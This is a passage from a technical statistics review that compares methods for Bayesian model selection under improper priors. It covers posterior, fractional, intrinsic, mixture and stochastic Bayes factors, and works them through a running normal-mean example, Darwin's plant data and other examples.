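Cross-validation favours model 1 when |z| exceeds 1.42, almost the same threshold as for the Hyvärinen score of the whole sample. When model 0 is true, cross-validation therefore also picks model 1 in about 16% of large samples. This matters less for prediction than for testing, because if θ is 0 and the analyst uses model 1 anyway, the predictive density is typically only about 2% lower with 25 observations, and the loss shrinks as n grows.

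Smith also considers a task in which the analyst predicts the rest of the data from the smallest possible training sample. The same argument leads to the geometric intrinsic Bayes factor, which is 2.44 for these data and favours model 1 only when |z| exceeds about 2.1. At z = 1.8 the two tasks lead to different models. The constant does not appear in either case, but the analyst has to say which prediction matters, which I think is a fairer thing to ask of a scientist than a value for c.

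Donald Rubin, another discussant, gave an example in which the purpose of the analysis mattered even more. He had estimated the total population of 804 cities from a random sample of 100, using models that transformed the data to normality. The model that fitted best by likelihood gave "atrocious" inferences for the total compared with a normal model that fitted obviously worse. Rubin therefore prefers to simulate new data from each fitted model and check whether they reproduce the features that matter for the problem. These checks use only posterior distributions, so they do not involve c. They can also reject every model being compared, which a Bayes factor cannot do.

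An analyst whose aim is prediction does not have to choose a model. Walter Gilks pointed out that averaging the predictions of several models works better than choosing one. However, the standard weights for the average are the posterior model probabilities, which depend on c.

### Averaging the likelihood over the posterior

Murray Aitkin's posterior Bayes factor, proposed in 1991, changes only one step of the usual calculation. It averages each model's likelihood over the posterior distribution of the parameters instead of the prior. The posterior is proper, so the result contains no constant. In the running example, averaging the likelihood over the N(0.5, 1/25) posterior gives its maximum divided by √2, and

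B10 = exp(z²/2) / √2 = 16.1.

With prior odds of 1, this would give model 1 a probability of 0.94.

This calculation uses the 25 observations twice, once to form the posterior and once in the likelihood. The value 16.1 is the ordinary Bayes factor that a second sample would provide if it exactly repeated the first. Bayesian Spectacles' *Prediction is Easy, Especially About the Past* objects that this double use favours the more complex model. In the earlier example of ten unknown means, each measured once with variance 1, the posterior Bayes factor favours the model with ten free means in about 73% of samples even when all ten means are zero.

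O'Hagan shows that when the simpler model is true, the posterior Bayes factor does not converge on it as the sample grows. On the scale of 2 ln B10, the penalty for an extra parameter is ln 2 at every sample size, whereas the BIC's is ln n. For a normal mean, B10 is at least 1/√2, so the probability of model 0 is at most 0.59, even if a million observations average exactly zero. If model 0 is true, B10 exceeds 1, favoring model 1, in about 40% of samples of any size.

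Aitkin replied that the posterior and fractional Bayes factors behave alike except when a point null is tested against a general alternative. In that case the fractional version can give strong support to a true null, but as a result gives weaker support to a true alternative. Aitkin simulated 100 observations from an exponential distribution and compared that model with the log-normal, which has one more parameter. The fractional Bayes factor identified the exponential more clearly, but the posterior Bayes factor did better when the data came from the log-normal. Aitkin found it puzzling that Bayesians insist on the large-sample behaviour of the BIC, which itself comes from conventional priors.

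Someone who expects small effects to be common may reasonably prefer a light penalty, but that does not make the result a probability. A model probability of 0.94 should come from using the data once to update the prior odds, and this method does not do that. O'Hagan adds that he sees no way to make the method coherent by stating the odds after a training sample, as one can for partial Bayes factors, because no data remain to update those odds.

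### One larger model

Andrew Gelman and Xiao-Li Meng prefer not to compare separate models. If one model is a special case of another, they work within the larger one and, where appropriate, use a prior that favours parameter values near the smaller one. In the running example, this means estimating θ. The posterior probability that |θ| is at most 0.1 is 0.021 under the flat prior, 0.025 under an N(0, 1) prior, and 0.14 under a prior with standard deviation 0.2, which favours values near zero. A narrow prior still affects the result, but widening the prior no longer moves the result towards the null.

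For models that are not nested, Gelman and Meng suggest adding a continuous parameter, with each original model corresponding to a particular value of it. Their example is Darwin's data, which contain outliers. George Box and George Tiao analysed these data in 1962 with a family of distributions, including the normal and the Laplace, in which one parameter controls how heavy the tails are. The analyst estimates this parameter along with the centre and the spread. All members of the family share the improper prior for the centre and spread, so its constant cancels from the posterior.

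Because the parameter is continuous, one can ask only about ranges of its values, such as how probable it is that the tails are heavier than normal, and not how probable it is that the errors are exactly normal. Ranges are enough for most applied questions.

O'Hagan thinks that Gelman and Meng "go too far" in suggesting that an extension always exists. One can always construct a model that contains two unrelated ones, but if their parameters have nothing in common, the artificial model does not help anyone state prior beliefs or find a value for c1/c0. The strength of this objection depends on the models. The exponential and the log-normal look unrelated, but the generalised gamma family contains the exponential and has the log-normal as a limit. Two mechanistic theories of how an epidemic spreads may have no such family, and O'Hagan's objection seems right for them.

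### Estimating a mixture weight

In 2014, Kaniav Kamary, Kerrie Mengersen, Christian Robert and Judith Rousseau proposed a general method that treats each observation as coming from model 1 with probability α and from model 0 with probability 1 − α, and then estimates α. A posterior for α concentrated near 1 favours model 1, and one near 0 favours model 0. Robert sees it as an advantage that the analyst needs no prior probabilities for the models and no marginal likelihoods, and can find that both models, or neither, are acceptable. The posterior for α replaces the posterior probability of a model but does not estimate it. A value of 0.7 means that the data look like a blend of the two models, and the analyst has to simulate from both to learn how large α must be to count as strong support for model 1.

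The analyst also needs a prior for α, usually a beta distribution symmetric around ½. Robert reports that α settles near the correct end of its range as the data grow, whichever beta prior one uses. The main example compares a Poisson model with a geometric model on 100 data sets of up to 1,000 observations each, simulated from a Poisson distribution with mean 4. Both models have the same mean λ, with the improper prior 1/λ, and the posterior for α moves towards the Poisson.

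Dawid and Musio object that the shared parameter does the work here, not the mixture. If both models have the same improper prior for the same parameter, the constant cancels from the ordinary Bayes factor too. For the Poisson against the geometric, that Bayes factor is

Γ(S + n) / (Γ(n) × n^S × x1! × … × xn!),

where S is the sum of the counts. (Robert's chapter misprints this formula.) A single positive count gives exactly 1, as one would hope. Four counts of 4 favour the Poisson by 14 to 1, while the counts 0, 1, 4 and 11, which have the same mean, favour the geometric by about 200 to 1.

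The mixture approach does not help when a parameter appears in only one model, which is where help is most needed. In the running example, θ appears only in model 1, and the mixture is the one from the previous section, for which a flat prior never gives a proper posterior. With an N(0, K) prior instead, the posterior for α tends, as K grows, to what it would be if every observation were known to come from model 0. With a beta(½, ½) prior for α and 25 observations, the posterior mean of α tends to 0.02 whatever the data.

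### Stochastic Bayes factors

In *Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026), Leonardo Egidi and Ioannis Ntzoufras proposed examining the whole distribution of a Bayes factor instead of a single value. They fit each model, simulate new data sets from its posterior predictive distribution, and compute the Bayes factor for each one. They call a model compatible if the observed Bayes factor is not extreme among the values simulated from that model. They say one model dominates another if only a small share of the simulated Bayes factors, such as 20%, favor the other.

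Robert remarked in 2014 that simulating from the posterior overcomes the indeterminacy caused by improper priors. The simulation does not depend on the arbitrary constant c, because the posterior does not. But each simulated Bayes factor still contains c, because it is the same function applied to new data. Robert wrote in a 2022 review that the Bayes factor "remains indeterminate, even with a well-defined predictive".

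In the running example with the flat prior, data sets simulated from model 1 have z distributed as N(2.5, 2), and those simulated from model 0 have z distributed as N(0, 1).

| c | Observed B10 | Share of simulated B10 below 1, data from model 0 | Share of simulated B10 below 1, data from model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.114 | 0.999 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
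| 10 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a model dominates depends on c. With a 20% limit, model 1 dominates on data simulated from model 1 when c = 1 but not when c = 0.1. When c = 10, it dominates even on data simulated from model 0.

Compatibility does not depend on c, because the constant multiplies the observed and simulated Bayes factors alike, but it adds little here. For model 0, the share of simulated Bayes factors at least as large as the observed one is 0.012, which is the classical p-value. For model 1, the observed Bayes factor falls almost exactly in the middle of the simulated ones, and would do so for any larger z, because the simulated data are centred on the observed mean. Egidi and Ntzoufras state a theorem that a true model passes the compatibility check with probability 1 − 2ε in large samples, where ε is the chosen tail probability. In this example a true model 1 with a nonzero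 mean passes essentially every time, so the theorem cannot hold as stated. Egidi and Ntzoufras acknowledge that the procedure uses the data twice and suggest splitting the data in future work.

Their regression examples do not test the claim about improper priors, because only the parameters common to both models have an improper prior. The coefficients being tested have proper normal priors, with a scale g that the analyst chooses. The constant cancels for the same reason as in Jeffreys's test, and g has the same role as the prior width.

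## How much the methods disagree on the same data

An analyst who wants a probability for each model, not just a choice between them, has to pick a method that produces a Bayes factor. How much the method matters depends on the data.

### The running example side by side

The table lists the main results for the 25 observations with z = 2.5. The implied constant is B10 divided by 11.4, and the probability of model 0 is calculated with prior odds of 1. The last column gives the z at which each method would favor neither model with 25 observations.

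| Method | B10 | Implied constant | P(model 0) | z at which B10 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior with c = 1 | 11.4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| Imagined observation at zero, or BIC | 4.55 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 1.79 |
| Fractional Bayes factor, b = 1/n | 4.02 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.83 |
| N(0, 1) prior | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.84 |
| Intrinsic prior, N(0, 2) | 3.00 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

The last four rows differ by a factor of at most 1.5, but the four methods are not independent. Each implied constant is the height of a normal curve centred on zero, and three of them come from the same curve, N(0, 1). The BIC uses its height at zero, 0.399. The fractional Bayes factor uses its height at the sample mean, 0.352. The exact Bayes factor uses its average height weighted by the likelihood of θ, 0.347. The intrinsic prior has twice the variance, so its curve is lower near zero.

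The flat prior with c = 1 is the outlier, with B10 = 11.4. Normal priors centred on zero give a B10 of at most 5.5. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* also uses a more general bound for comparison, in which the Bayes factor for the null is at least −e p ln p, where p is the p-value. Here that limits B10 to 6.7. A proper prior can reach 11.4 only if it is concentrated on effects of roughly the right sign and size.

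If the null is true, about 3% of samples have |z| between 1.79 and 2.00, where the last four methods do not all favour the same model. Including the flat prior in the comparison widens the region of disagreement to 1.18–2.00, which contains about 20% of samples under the null.

The spread is larger if the variance is unknown. With t = 2.5, B10 is 5.1 for Spiegelhalter and Smith's method, 4.05 for the fractional Bayes factor with b = 2/n, 3.6 for the BIC, 3.1 for a normal prior on the standardised effect, 2.27 for Jeffreys's Cauchy prior and 2.25 for the intrinsic prior. The probability of the null therefore ranges from 0.16 to 0.31. Berger and Pericchi explain that in large samples the fractional Bayes factor behaves like the one from Jeffreys's Cauchy prior multiplied by √π, or 1.77, which they describe as a bias of about 77% towards model 1. This accounts for the gap between the two methods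 here, since 2.27 × 1.77 is 4.02, close to 4.05. They warn that the bias can be much larger in a regression that tests several coefficients at once.

### Darwin's plants

O'Hagan compared several methods on a data set with outliers, Charles Darwin's 15 differences in height between cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. O'Hagan divided the differences by 20, treated them as normal with variance 1, and tested whether the mean is 1. (Darwin's own question was whether the mean is zero.) The rescaled sample mean is 1.047, so z is only 0.18 and all the methods favour the null. The table therefore gives the Bayes factor for the null (1/B10).

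| Method | Bayes factor for the null | Implied constant | P(null) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior with c = 1 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| BIC | 3.81 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Fractional, b = 1/n | 3.81 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Median intrinsic | 4.87 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Intrinsic prior | 5.48 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Intrinsic, arithmetic mean of B10 | 6.62 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Intrinsic, geometric mean | 20.1 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
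| Intrinsic, arithmetic mean of 1/B10 | 3,364 | 0.0005 | 0.9997 |

O'Hagan prints 20.8 for the geometric mean, but the logarithm printed beside it gives 20.1.

Because the sample mean is almost exactly at the null value (z is near zero), the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the Bayes factor is determined almost entirely by the implied constant. The BIC and the fractional Bayes factor both reduce to about √15 = 3.87.

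The results in the bottom two rows come from the outliers. The smallest rescaled measurement is −3.35. If it is the training observation, model 1 starts with a prior centred on −3.35 and predicts the remaining 14 measurements, which average 1.36, so badly that the partial Bayes factor favours the null by 49,000 to 1. This one training sample supplies 97% of the total when one averages 1/B10, but almost nothing when one averages B10, as Berger and Pericchi advise.

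The geometric mean depends on the average squared distance of the measurements from the null value, which is 3.3. If this average were 1, as the null model implies, the geometric mean would be 6.3 instead of 20.1. The sample variance is 3.6, and a normal sample of this size with variance 1 would have a variance that large less than once in 100,000 times. Both models therefore understate the spread. David Cox remarked in the discussion of the paper that a model can have a large Bayes factor in its favour and still fit very badly, as these data show. The obvious fix is to treat the variance as unknown, and the BIC then gives 3.85, practically the same as before.

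Adrian Raftery used the same data to argue that sensitivity to the prior is often harmless. His three prior widths, discussed earlier, gave Bayes factors for the null between 3.9 and 11.5. These differ by less than a factor of three, which Raftery noted is "not worth more than a bare mention" as evidence, and they lead to the same conclusion. He thought the geometric result was too big because it corresponds to a prior standard deviation of more than 5.

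The argument works for Darwin's data partly because |z| is below 1, in which case no normal prior centred on the null can favour model 1, whatever its width. In the running example, the widest of the three priors brings B10 most of the way down to 1. Whether a factor of three is harmless depends on how far the Bayes factors are from 1.

### Which methods lean towards the simpler model

K. D. S. Young, another discussant, compared five methods for testing a specified mean in a normal linear model. In order of decreasing support for the simpler model, they were:

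1. the intrinsic Bayes factor
2. the fractional Bayes factor
3. Spiegelhalter and Smith's Bayes factor
4. the pseudo-Bayes factor from leave-one-out prediction
5. Aitkin's posterior Bayes factor.

The running example follows this order, with B10 equal to 3.02, 4.02, 4.55, 8.3 and 16.1. When Young tested whether a regression slope is zero, the second and third methods swapped order if the data supported a nonzero slope. For a normal mean with known variance, Young showed that the logarithms of these two Bayes factors differ by half the squared distance between the sample mean and the null value. That is 0.125 here, which explains the gap between 4.02 and 4.55. The gap is negligible when the sample mean is near the null value and large when it is several standard deviations of one observation away, where the evidence is usually overwhelming.

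L. I. Pettit found a more worrying disagreement in the outlier problem described earlier, with nine ordinary measurements and a suspect tenth. Spiegelhalter and Smith's method reaches Pettit's threshold, a Bayes factor of about 55, when the tenth measurement is 3.2. Pettit reported that the fractional Bayes factor reaches it at 4.1 and called it "very conservative". Under O'Hagan's definition, with b = 3/10, the value is actually about 4.6, so the method is even more conservative than Pettit reported. At 3.2 the fractional Bayes factor is only 10.5.

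O'Hagan attributed this caution partly to the data used for training, here 30% of the likelihood, and partly to the method's implicit assumption of a perfectly matching training sample. His correction for the training data raises the 10.5 to 29, still half of what Spiegelhalter and Smith's method gives.

Pettit found the same pattern in a regression data set and in samples of counts. The methods diverge when the minimal training sample is a large part of the data, so the running example, with one parameter and 25 observations, favours agreement.

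### A one-sided test

Berger and Pericchi compared the default methods on six test problems. In one, the observations follow an exponential distribution with unknown mean θ, and the hypotheses are that θ is below or above a target value θ0. Both use the improper prior 1/θ. If the prior's arbitrary constant is the same on both sides of θ0, the posterior probability of each hypothesis comes directly from the posterior distribution of θ and equals the one-sided p-value for testing that hypothesis.

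Suppose ten components last on average 1.6 times the target lifetime, with a median of 1.11 times the target, as one would expect from exponential data. The probability that the true mean is below the target is then

- 0.04 from the posterior distribution of θ
- 0.08 from the median intrinsic Bayes factor
- 0.15 from the fractional Bayes factor with b = 1/n.

The two Bayes factors assume equal prior odds, but Berger and Pericchi found that the priors that would reproduce them in large samples favor "below the target". The implied prior odds are 1.46 to 1 for the median version and 2.67 to 1 for the fractional version. Berger and Pericchi consider the second a serious bias. For one-sided tests, they prefer another form of intrinsic Bayes factor, which compares both hypotheses with a model that leaves θ unrestricted.

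However, they do not conclude that 0.04 is the right answer. The direct calculation uses a very wide prior, and for large samples it gives the less favoured hypothesis roughly the lowest probability that any reasonable prior would. People who ask whether θ is above or below θ0 usually expect it to be fairly close to θ0. A prior that reflects this gives a less extreme answer, and with only ten observations the difference is noticeable.

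### Dividing up the alternatives

Two analysts can also apply the same Bayes factor method to the same data and report different probabilities for the null. *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (Mulder, 2026) reanalyses an experiment on whether people think that a female job applicant suffered discrimination. The null hypothesis is that the standardised effects of feminist identification and stigma consciousness are both zero. One analyst compares it with the alternative that at least one effect is not zero. Another splits this alternative into two hypotheses, one in which both effects are positive and that of feminist identification is larger, and one that covers all the remaining cases. Each analyst gives their hypotheses equal prior probabilities.

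| Bayes factor method | P(null), two hypotheses | P(null), three hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted fractional | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| JZS (based on Cauchy priors) | 0.81 | 0.47 |

With two hypotheses, the odds for the null are about 32 to 1 under the first method and 4 to 1 under the second. This gap is much bigger than in most of the running example, probably because the test involves two parameters and a difference in prior width affects the odds once for each. Splitting the alternative then changes the null's probability by a further 0.11 or 0.34.

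In the three-way analysis, the JZS method gives the specific ordering of the effects a probability of 0.46, while the other analyst gives the broader claim that at least one effect is nonzero a probability of only 0.19. These results are inconsistent because the specific claim implies the broader one, so it should not be more probable.

Mulder proposes deriving the prior probabilities of all the hypotheses from a single prior on the parameters. In this example, the null gets a prior probability of 0.25, the ordering 0.026 and the remaining alternative 0.724. The null's posterior probability no longer depends on how an analyst divides the alternative. It still depends on the prior for the effects, so the gap between the two Bayes factor methods remains.

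### What would make a constant right

Berger and Pericchi give two arguments for their principle that a default method should match an actual Bayes factor under a reasonable prior. First, one can see a method's biases far more precisely from the prior behind it than from its general properties. Second, statisticians already know how to interpret Bayes factors but would have to learn how to interpret a new measure of evidence. Berger and Pericchi cite the p-value as a warning, since most users misread it as the probability of the hypothesis.

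The running example shows how much each proposed criterion settles:

| Criterion | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (the true model wins as n grows) | A constant that grows like √n, and the posterior Bayes factor | Any c fixed in advance |
| Invariance to units | c = 1 per metre or per centimetre | Any multiple of 1/σ |
| Predictive matching (a minimal sample favours neither model) | Unequal constants for a shared σ | Any symmetric proper prior for the standardised effect |
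| Agreement with a real prior | Priors with total mass other than one | Any proper prior |

The predictive matching entry assumes unknown variance. With known variance, the only proper prior that gives a Bayes factor of 1 for every possible single observation is the one that puts all its mass on θ = 0.

The priors N(0, 1), N(0, 2) and N(0, 100) pass the other three tests equally well, and their Bayes factors are 3.96, 3.00 and 0.45. The word "reasonable" in Berger and Pericchi's principle excludes N(0, 100), but that is a judgement about the size of plausible effects. The criteria determine the unit in which to express c, but not its value.

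Most default methods supply the number by letting the prior carry about as much information as one observation. But what counts as one observation depends on how the experimenter recorded the data. If the experimenter recorded only five averages of five measurements each, the sample mean and z are unchanged, but each recorded value has variance 0.2. The BIC rises from 4.55 to 10.2, the Bayes factor under a prior worth one recorded value rises from 3.96 to 5.5, and the one under the intrinsic prior rises from 3.00 to 5.2. Recording the data this way changes the results more than switching among the last four methods in the first table does. Berger and Pericchi advise applying intrinsic Bayes factors to raw data, but they concede that some data, such as a continuously recorded process, have no natural raw observation.

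The criteria can also conflict. The geometric intrinsic Bayes factor responds to the excess variance in Darwin's data, but it is not an ordinary Bayes factor. Another conflict arises in comparisons of several regression models. A popular extension of Jeffreys's Cauchy prior compares each model with the largest one, and the largest model's prior changes from one comparison to the next. The resulting Bayes factors are consistent with each other, but no single set of priors produces them. Berger and Pericchi do not consider this a particularly serious flaw, so they allow some departure from their own principle.

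### Refusing a default or accepting one

Some statisticians want no default at all. Lindley held that only the scientist's own prior will do, and Lavine and Wolpert held that the investigator must specify the alternative in more detail. George Barnard proposed asking the client for a genuine prior under each model and computing a "client's Bayes factor" from the two. Barnard also denied that every problem of inference has to end in a posterior distribution. His example was a set of industrial accident records from the First World War, which fitted two theories equally well: that some workers are more accident-prone than others, and that one accident makes the next more likely. No choice of constant can make such data distinguish between the theories, and Barnard thought the statistician should then tell the client so.

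Others accept a default for limited purposes. Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman recommended the BIC in moderately large samples, the only situation where they considered an automatic method appropriate. Raftery was uneasy that statisticians kept proposing vague priors, finding difficulties and adjusting the priors, and he had come to prefer proper priors in the style of Jeffreys. Aart de Vos saw a contradiction in offering an answer that hardly depends on the prior while stressing how much Bayes factors depend on it. O'Hagan conceded that the fractional Bayes factor was "far from an ultimate solution" and suggested that statisticians might do well not to rely on just one method.

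Berger and Pericchi defend defaults on practical grounds. Analysts often start with many models, and eliciting a careful prior for every parameter of every model would waste the limited time of the experts. Their advice depends on the problem:

- A well-studied conventional prior is best where one exists and the audience will accept it, especially in small samples.
- The BIC is safe when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters.
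- Intrinsic Bayes factors have the widest range of use, if the analyst can compute them.
- Fractional Bayes factors are easier to compute and suit many standard problems in between.

For extremely small samples they doubt that any default is sensible.

The review by Llorente and colleagues is stricter and does not allow improper priors in model selection, a rule that Martino and Llorente later relaxed for shared parameters. It describes hierarchical priors, priors based on the likelihood, the various partial Bayes factors and predictive comparisons as possible solutions, each with drawbacks. It also suggests that sensitivity to the prior can be a benefit, because it lets the analyst choose a point between underfitting and overfitting. This freedom is very large in the running example, where proper priors can produce any B10 from 0 up to 22.8, the value for a prior concentrated entirely on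 the observed mean.

Reporting a bound avoids picking one prior from this range. Berger and Pericchi consider a bound over a wide class of priors more compelling than any default answer, but they note that often only a lower or only an upper bound is available. For the 25 observations, normal priors centred on zero give the null a posterior probability of at least 0.15 at equal prior odds, but there is no useful upper bound.
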